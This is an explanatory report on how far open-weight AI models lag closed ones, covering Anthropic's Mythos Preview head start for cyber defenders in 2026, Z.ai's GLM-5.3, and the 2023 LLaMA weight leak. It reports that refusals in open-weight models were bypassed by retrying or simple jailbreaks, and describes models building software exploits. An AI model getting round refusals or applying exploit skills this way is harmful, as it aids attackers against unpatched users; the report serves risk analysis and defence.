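# Leaked and stolen AI model weights and the lag between open and closed models

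## What model weights are and why the open-weight lag matters

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts what text comes next. The weights start out random, and in training a computer cluster adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good. Further training enables the model to answer questions, write software or work through a task on its own. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has a trillion weights, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

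Anyone with a model's weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is made by the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded its weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and tested the model on its own cloud servers. No queries went to Z.ai, so the company could not see what the testers asked or stop them.

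GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights for download. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed. Their developers don't publish the weights, and everyone else uses the models through the developer's service or an approved host. Most frontier models (the most capable at a given date) are closed. The best open-weight models follow some months behind, and people thinking about AI risk often treat those months as time to prepare. A leak or theft of a closed model's weights could end that lag immediately.

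### What a developer loses with the file

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer controls or has approved, so the developer can monitor use, screen requests and answers with classifiers (smaller models that look for dangerous content), ban users, fix a safeguard when someone finds a way round it, and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that all these measures depend on control over access, which the developer permanently loses when the weights are published.

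Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that is copied along with the weights, because it is part of them. But anyone who holds the weights can change them, and AISI considers refusal training often easy to reverse. Sometimes users can get past refusals without changing the weights. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, the model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

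A developer also cannot recall a copy. Copying leaves the original in place, each copy works as well as the original, and nothing in the file connects it to the company that made it. The developer can ask websites to take down links and can go to court, but neither step removes a copy from the hard drive of someone it cannot identify. A person running such a copy is an uncontrolled user, meaning someone who has the model on hardware where the developer cannot monitor use, enforce safeguards or withdraw access.

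Outsiders can get hold of a model, or of what it can do, by several routes:

- In a deliberate open release, the developer publishes the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2.
- In a leak, someone who received the weights legitimately publishes them.
- In a theft, someone with no right to the weights takes them, and may then publish them or keep them.
- In an access breach, someone uses a closed model through its service without authorisation and never obtains the weights.
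- In distillation, someone trains one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities.

A leak and an open release have much the same effect, because both make the weights available to anyone. But a developer planning a release can choose the date and decide beforehand which capabilities to make available. It also has reasons to release. Users can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it, no provider can change or discontinue it under them, and some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to weights. If a thief keeps stolen weights private, one person or organisation can use the model without the developer's control, but the public has no more access than before. After an access breach, the developer can still shut off the unauthorised access.

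### How to measure the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It performed about as well on AISI's tests of specific cyber skills as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. The releases were 131 days apart, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives as 4.3 months.

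The subtraction is easy. Deciding which closed model GLM-5.2 "matched" is much harder, and the answer depends on the test.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Release of that model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own account of its coding ability | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 16 April 2026 (Opus 4.7) | 61 days at most |
| AISI, specific cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
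| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days |
| AISI, long simulated cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days |

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag range from two months to nearly seven. A software-engineering test that CAISI built and has not published gives good reason to distrust the two-month estimate. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI put GLM-5.2 significantly below even Opus 4.6.

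Any such figure gives the age of the closed capability that open-weight models have just reached. A defender would like to know how long today's best closed model will go unmatched, but nobody can measure that until an open-weight model matches it. The lag also grows every day that no better open-weight model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

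These calculations measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters a good deal for theft, because a thief inside a developer's network could take a model before its release.

### The main estimates, and why they differ

The most widely used general figures come from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), or about 7 index points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for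 a time in 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, so far that year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test for significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

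That is a generous rule, and the result is sensitive to it. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. A rough cross-check points the same way. Epoch AI has the frontier advancing by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take

$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 7 \text{ months}.$$

Four months is therefore near the low end of the range that Epoch AI's data support. The apparent increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first estimate had a wide margin of error and Epoch AI changed its averaging method before making the second.

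Epoch AI also gives reasons to think its method understates the gap. Developers do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. A developer can tune a model towards a public benchmark, or accidentally train it on the questions, which raises the model's score more than its ability.

Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The comparison sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each threshold. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and it has grown since. The private figure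 may be partly an artefact, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, where a faulty set-up can lower the score. Several of the "private" benchmarks are also only partly private.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, shows the same split within one model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as capable as closed models that were two months old. On benchmarks that CAISI (2026) committed to in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap between V4-Pro and closed models varied by test, which helps reconcile these results. V4-Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91% on a well-known public test of graduate-level science, but their scores were 44% and 60% on CAISI's unpublished software test, and 46% and 63% on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning.

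To get from such scores to a single lag, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale V4-Pro stood at 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, at 1,260. That distance makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task more than twelve times as high, which the phrase "eight months behind" does not really convey.

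The choice of benchmarks is also a problem when comparing models over longer periods. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure all historical models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is suited to models from a particular era. In CAISI's mathematics results, for example, GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and the best closed models all score above 95% on the same competition problems, so those problems show almost no gap between open and closed models.

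Other general estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Raschka's simpler method, which looks only for the first closed model with an equal or better index score, puts several flagship releases since 2024 between 71 and 175 days behind at launch.

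### The lag in cyber capability

For misuse, the lag in a specific dangerous skill matters more than the average lag across skills. AISI evaluated cyberattack skills and found that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

The lower end of that range comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI grades each task by the expertise typically needed to solve it: 18 are for someone technical with little security background, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models of four months earlier at all four levels. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which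 was released five months earlier.

The upper end comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. A full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

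AISI gives the ranges less weight than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges, and because a model that stalls on one may lack long-term planning as much as hacking skill. The ranges also lack active defenders. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

It is too early to call the narrowing a trend. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 that July and found it significantly below the most recent cyber-capable frontier models. By October the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier, near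 the top of AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of the scores behind this comparison rest on only a few tests.

### The lag as preparation time

AISI says it measures the gap because it provides "a preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same capabilities become available without the safeguards. On this reasoning, a dangerous capability appears first in a closed model, whose developer can restrict attackers and give defenders early access. Defenders use the model to find and repair weaknesses, and institutions adjust their rules and habits. When an open-weight model reaches the same level some months later, uncontrolled users gain the capability too, but by then the world is better protected. The head start is the part of the lag that defenders and institutions can use to prepare. Its length depends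 on how soon they get access, how fast they work, and whether the closed model's weights stay with the developer in the meantime.

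## The head start given by Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic deliberately used the lag to give defenders a head start. It had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April it announced that it did not plan to release the model generally. Selected defenders would get it first, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

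A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Models that anyone could buy access to were already finding vulnerabilities in large numbers, but Anthropic worried more about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those into a complete attack. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several vulnerabilities to get from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. The maintainers had patched those flaws by the time of the announcement. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish both AISI cyber ranges.

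OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the tests in the UK cyber evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Within weeks, therefore, Anthropic was no longer the only company whose model had these skills. Defenders kept their head start, though, because GPT-5.5 was also closed and OpenAI could decide who used it for security work.

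### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

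The update has no figure for how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired. There are figures for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself, and they are much less encouraging:

| Anthropic's scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, to 22 May | High or critical vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate of severity | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
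| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 bugs that Anthropic had reported to them, some of which they had asked to receive unchecked. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted findings of every severity and got a lower rate of about 6% (97 patches for 1,596 reports to 281 projects).

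Timing explains some of this. The finder of a flaw conventionally keeps the details private for 90 days so that the maintainers can fix it, and most of those periods still had weeks to run. Anthropic also thinks it missed some unannounced patches. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities. It gives the average time to patch a serious bug as two weeks, which is probably too low, since an average taken this early presumably leaves out the bugs that nobody had fixed yet.

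The checks are also a reason to be careful with the headline count. About 91% of the open-source findings that people reviewed were real, but only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. It isn't clear how many of the partners' 10,000 findings had been reviewed similarly.

Companies fixing their own code moved faster than volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, so part of the defensive work that spring did not require privileged access to Mythos Preview.

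On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Roughly 200 organisations had access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need it. It also predicts that many other AI companies will have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

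### How GLM-5.3 ended the period

The first open-weight candidate took less than three months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds before. According to the same article, Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training could be released with the weights.

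The delay also applied only to the weights. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from the day of the announcement. Z.ai had used GLM-5.3 to find more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, about half of them of medium severity or higher, and two weeks is a short time to repair that many. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, or on 25 August according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The model's page on Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, though that figure may count some users several times.

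Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, suggests that the end of a head start is hard to forecast. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was released only 59 days before the announcement, and all of the improvement came from further training. Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 39 within six hours, GLM-5.3 solved 130, and the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison solved 293. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8%. By Z.ai's own numbers, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed models of August at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting them.

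### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Z.ai compared its model with newer closed models, so its table cannot settle whether GLM-5.3 had reached the level of April. Anthropic tested that directly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the control of developers with strong safeguards. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the score: GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. If both models had 410 independent attempts, the standard error of the difference is

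$$\sqrt{410\,(0.122 \times 0.878 + 0.137 \times 0.863)} \approx 10,$$

so a gap of six is well within chance.

Fasano and colleagues also tried to bypass GLM-5.3's refusals. Simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while none of the same attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison inherently favours closed models, but it is the right one for assessing the head start because an attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 only has to get past its refusals.

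Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a policy of restricted release to defend, so other testers' results matter here. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. On 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which it found to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This matches Anthropic's ranking but doesn't show how far the model is from closed ones. The security firm Irregular found a clearer gap. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leading models.

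Epoch AI's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. On 16 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 lagged the closed frontier by six to seven months on its cyber index. Counting back from the model's release in August gives January or February, when the closed frontier was around Opus 4.6 and Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would then still have been a step behind Mythos Preview. Counting back from mid-October gives a range from mid-March to mid-April, which includes the Mythos Preview announcement on 7 April, and the disagreement mostly disappears.

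Even on the first reading, both results could be right. Anthropic measured exploit-building, where GLM-5.3 had improved most, while an index also covers skills where it had improved less. Irregular's result suggests that carrying out long, multi-stage attacks is one of those skills. An attacker who already knows how to move through a network may need only the exploit, so Anthropic's test deserves more weight in deciding when the head start ended than its narrow scope suggests.

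### How long the head start lasted

| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 22 May | Partners' count passes 10,000 vulnerabilities | 1.5 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 1.8 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 2.3 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and opens it to subscribers | 4.2 |
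| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 4.7 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | 5.4 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its test | 5.7 |
| 16 October | Epoch AI publishes its cyber estimate | 6.3 |

The best estimate of the head start is 4.7 months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the day anyone could download a model about as good at building exploits. Counting to 14 August gives 4.2 months, but Z.ai could still monitor and ban users for the two weeks after that. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was somewhat longer than either figure.

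SecureWorld's *Alert* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was already in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting certain vulnerabilities in June, which would make the head start only 2.3 months. The comparison centres on one type of flaw, in which a web application lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. Z.ai's later figures show that GLM-5.2 was poor at building exploits, and exploits were the main reason for restricting Mythos Preview. So 2.3 months is a fair measure of the head start only for that type of flaw.

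By contrast, Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models take six to seven months to match closed ones across cyber skills implies that Mythos Preview would have gone unmatched until some time between 7 October and 7 November. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind. GLM-5.3 would have cut about two months from the seven that a defender had planned on in April, at least for exploits.

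### If the weights had escaped in April

No weights of Mythos Preview are known to have been leaked or stolen, although contractors did use the model without authorisation. If someone had published the weights on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement, defenders would have had a head start of 21 days instead of 143.

The share of repairs lost would probably have been larger than the 85% of time lost, because patching comes well after vulnerabilities are found. By 22 May, more than three weeks after the imagined leak, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the serious vulnerabilities reported to them, so they had patched at most 75 by 28 April. The 150 organisations that joined in June, including operators of power grids and hospitals, would have had no time with the model before attackers had it. For the 530 vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, the last of the 90-day periods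 ended around 20 August, eight days before Z.ai published its weights. The real head start was therefore just long enough for one round of private repair, which would barely have begun by the time of the leak.

Attackers with the leaked model could have searched the same public code as Anthropic, and would presumably have found many of the same flaws. Patches would also have helped them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack needs only one click from the victim. A leaked Mythos Preview might have done the same with the patches from Project Glasswing, in which case each patch would have exposed users until they installed it.

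Some things would have limited the harm. The partners would have kept their access, defenders outside the programme could also have used the leaked model, and attackers would have needed expensive hardware to run it. Events since the release of GLM-5.3 also give some reason to doubt the worst forecasts. Blanco reports that, in the view of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to that model as of 6 October. But this is weak evidence about what would have happened in April, because attackers seldom announce which tools they used, five or six weeks is a short time in which to trace an attack, and GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent months patching.

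This all assumes a public leak. If a thief had kept the weights private, Anthropic and its partners might not have known that the head start was over, and might have kept reporting flaws at a pace that suited overworked maintainers.

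## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

In March 2023 someone published the weights of LLaMA, a model from Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta had given the weights to researchers whose applications it approved and did not allow them to pass the files on, so the model was neither fully closed nor open-weight. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

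### From application form to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), few researchers could study large language models because training and running them took so much computing power, and smaller models would help. To prevent misuse, Meta would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, under a noncommercial licence. Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the setup instructions in Meta's *LLaMA*, approved applicants received a download link by email and pasted it into a short script that fetched the weights.

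The arrangement lasted a week, until a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent on 3 March. A torrent lets people download files from one another instead of from a central server. The date comes from The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening before and gives the username as "llamanon".

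Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The proposal also included the link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock it. A reader commented under Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that the proposal had been up for days.

The torrent's slow speed led to a second leak. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, found the leaker's personal link from Meta in his half-finished download. The link still worked and was nearly 20 times as fast as the torrent. Presser publicised it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had a full copy on a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads. His download page lists the total size as 235 gigabytes. The four LLaMA models have 117.4 billion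 weights in total, which at two bytes each take up almost exactly that much space, so the copy was complete.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. It continued to share the model with approved researchers.

Meta also began sending takedown requests, the first within about a week. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) told GitHub that Presser's project infringed its copyright, and GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, 403 in total. This had little effect on the supply of weights, because Presser's project was a script that fetched the files from elsewhere and the torrent did not depend on GitHub. No court had ruled on whether copyright protects model weights.

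### Why a leak was likely and hard to trace

When a developer gives the same file to many people, only one of them has to publish it. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a probability $p$ of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak would be 63% with 1,000 recipients and over 99% with 5,000. These numbers are illustrative, because it isn't clear how many people Meta had approved by 3 March. By July Meta had received more than 100,000 requests, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023). Careful vetting reduces the chance that any one recipient will leak, but a programme meant to widen access keeps adding recipients. The Mistral leak of January 2024 also began with someone who had legitimate access.

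Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked model contained a unique identifier, put there to catch leakers. Presser gave a more specific and more plausible account, in which the identifier was the download link, which the leaker had accidentally left among the files. He expected Meta to find the recipient by checking the link against its records, and he did not think the leaker worked at Meta.

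The weights themselves probably held no clue to who leaked them. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with an official copy and told The Verge that they matched. If every recipient had the same files, a leaker who deleted the link could have been anyone Meta had approved. The link identifies the person Meta sent it to, but that person may not be the leaker, because anyone who got hold of the link could use it, as Presser did. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

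### How LLaMA compared with other models

Meta's paper *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta trained relatively small models on unusually large amounts of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This takes more computing power in training than the most efficient approach would, but the finished model needs less to run. The 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many weights, and the 65-billion-weight version was competitive with Google's much larger PaLM.

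One of the benchmarks, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing would score about 25%. The scores below come from the LLaMA paper, except for GPT-4's, which OpenAI reported when it released the model on 14 March.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Availability in March 2023 | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | Open | 33.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | Closed | 43.9% |
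| LLaMA-13B | 13 | Leaked | 46.9% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 | Open | 55.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 | Leaked | 63.4% |
| Chinchilla | 70 | Closed | 67.5% |
| PaLM | 540 | Closed | 69.3% |
| code-davinci-002 | Undisclosed | Closed | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Closed | 86.4% |

Before the leak, the best open-weight model in the table was 22 points behind the best closed one. The leak reduced the gap to 14 points, but the release of GPT-4 eleven days later widened it to 23.

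The table probably understates what the leak gave to people outside Meta's programme. Google had tuned Flan-T5 to follow instructions, which helps on a test like this, whereas LLaMA had no such tuning. Among the untuned models, LLaMA-65B scored almost twice as high as GPT-NeoX-20B. When Touvron and colleagues briefly tuned LLaMA-65B on instructions, its score rose to 68.9%. The torrent did not include that version, but people with the leaked weights could try similar tuning.

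Even so, LLaMA was well behind the closed frontier. Its untuned score was between those of two DeepMind models, Gopher (60.0%) and Chinchilla, which DeepMind had described in December 2021 and March 2022. That puts LLaMA 11 to 15 months behind closed models, and the true lag may have been longer, since DeepMind had presumably finished both models some time before describing them. The leak also did not give people a model as capable as GPT-4. By Epoch AI's count, open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

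### What people did with the weights

According to Presser, the early consensus among users on Twitter was that LLaMA was bad, and he had begun to believe it. The problem turned out to be the default settings in Meta's sample code, which made the output too random and did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. Presser changed the settings and published the fix on 7 March, four days after the leak. He then judged LLaMA close to GPT-3.

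Hardware was also less of an obstacle than it first appeared. Most people did not own machines that could run the largest version, as Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, said in The Verge on 8 March, but they could rent the hardware or use a smaller version. The largest version has 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits with some loss of quality, cuts this to 65 gigabytes at one byte each. By 5 March one user was running the quantised model on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour, according to Presser's page.

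The smaller versions soon ran on equipment people had at home:

- By 9 March, cedrickchee (2023), in *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer*, had instructions for graphics cards with only 6 gigabytes of memory.
- On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion version working on a MacBook.
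- By 14 March the model was running on an old Pixel 5 phone at one token per second, as reported by Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

Much of this depended on the leak. Without it, a licensed researcher could still have written the same software, but far fewer people would have had weights to run, and volunteers would have had less reason to improve the software so quickly.

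The best-known models built on LLaMA owed less to the leak. On 13 March a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). The team trained it on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a form of distillation. The whole process cost less than $600. In a preliminary evaluation, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003.

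VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* confirms that Stanford had the weights under Meta's research licence, so Alpaca would have existed without the leak. The leak let many more people repeat the recipe without asking Meta. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Stanford did not publish Alpaca's weights at first because it was still discussing the matter with Meta.

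At the end of March, LMSYS, a group of university researchers, released Vicuna, a chatbot trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. To respect Meta's licence, LMSYS published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to the original weights, and anyone without Meta's approval needed a leaked copy to do so. Others soon posted the combined files. In edmundronald's thread *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, a user suggested that a torrent would protect one such copy from a takedown by Meta.

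The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) lists many more descendants of LLaMA and its successor, including Koala, Gorilla and Vigogne. They can't all be credited to the leak, since researchers at universities and companies could apply for access to LLaMA, and after July 2023 they could download Llama 2.

### Predicted harms and the senators' letter

The most common prediction was fraud and spam. "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote after the leak. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* added disinformation to the list, but noted that tuning the model for specific harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill. It also quoted Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position because its model was still relatively closed to the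 general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Stanford's caution with Alpaca supports Meserole's point, since the licence still restrained people who respected it.

On 6 June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warning of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They argued that Meta should have foreseen the model's spread, given how little the company had done to prevent it, and that Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model through a service it controlled.

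They also compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. When asked to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. The comparison describes the two products fairly, but the leak did not cause this weakness. LLaMA had not been fine-tuned or trained to refuse requests, and approved researchers had received it in the same condition.

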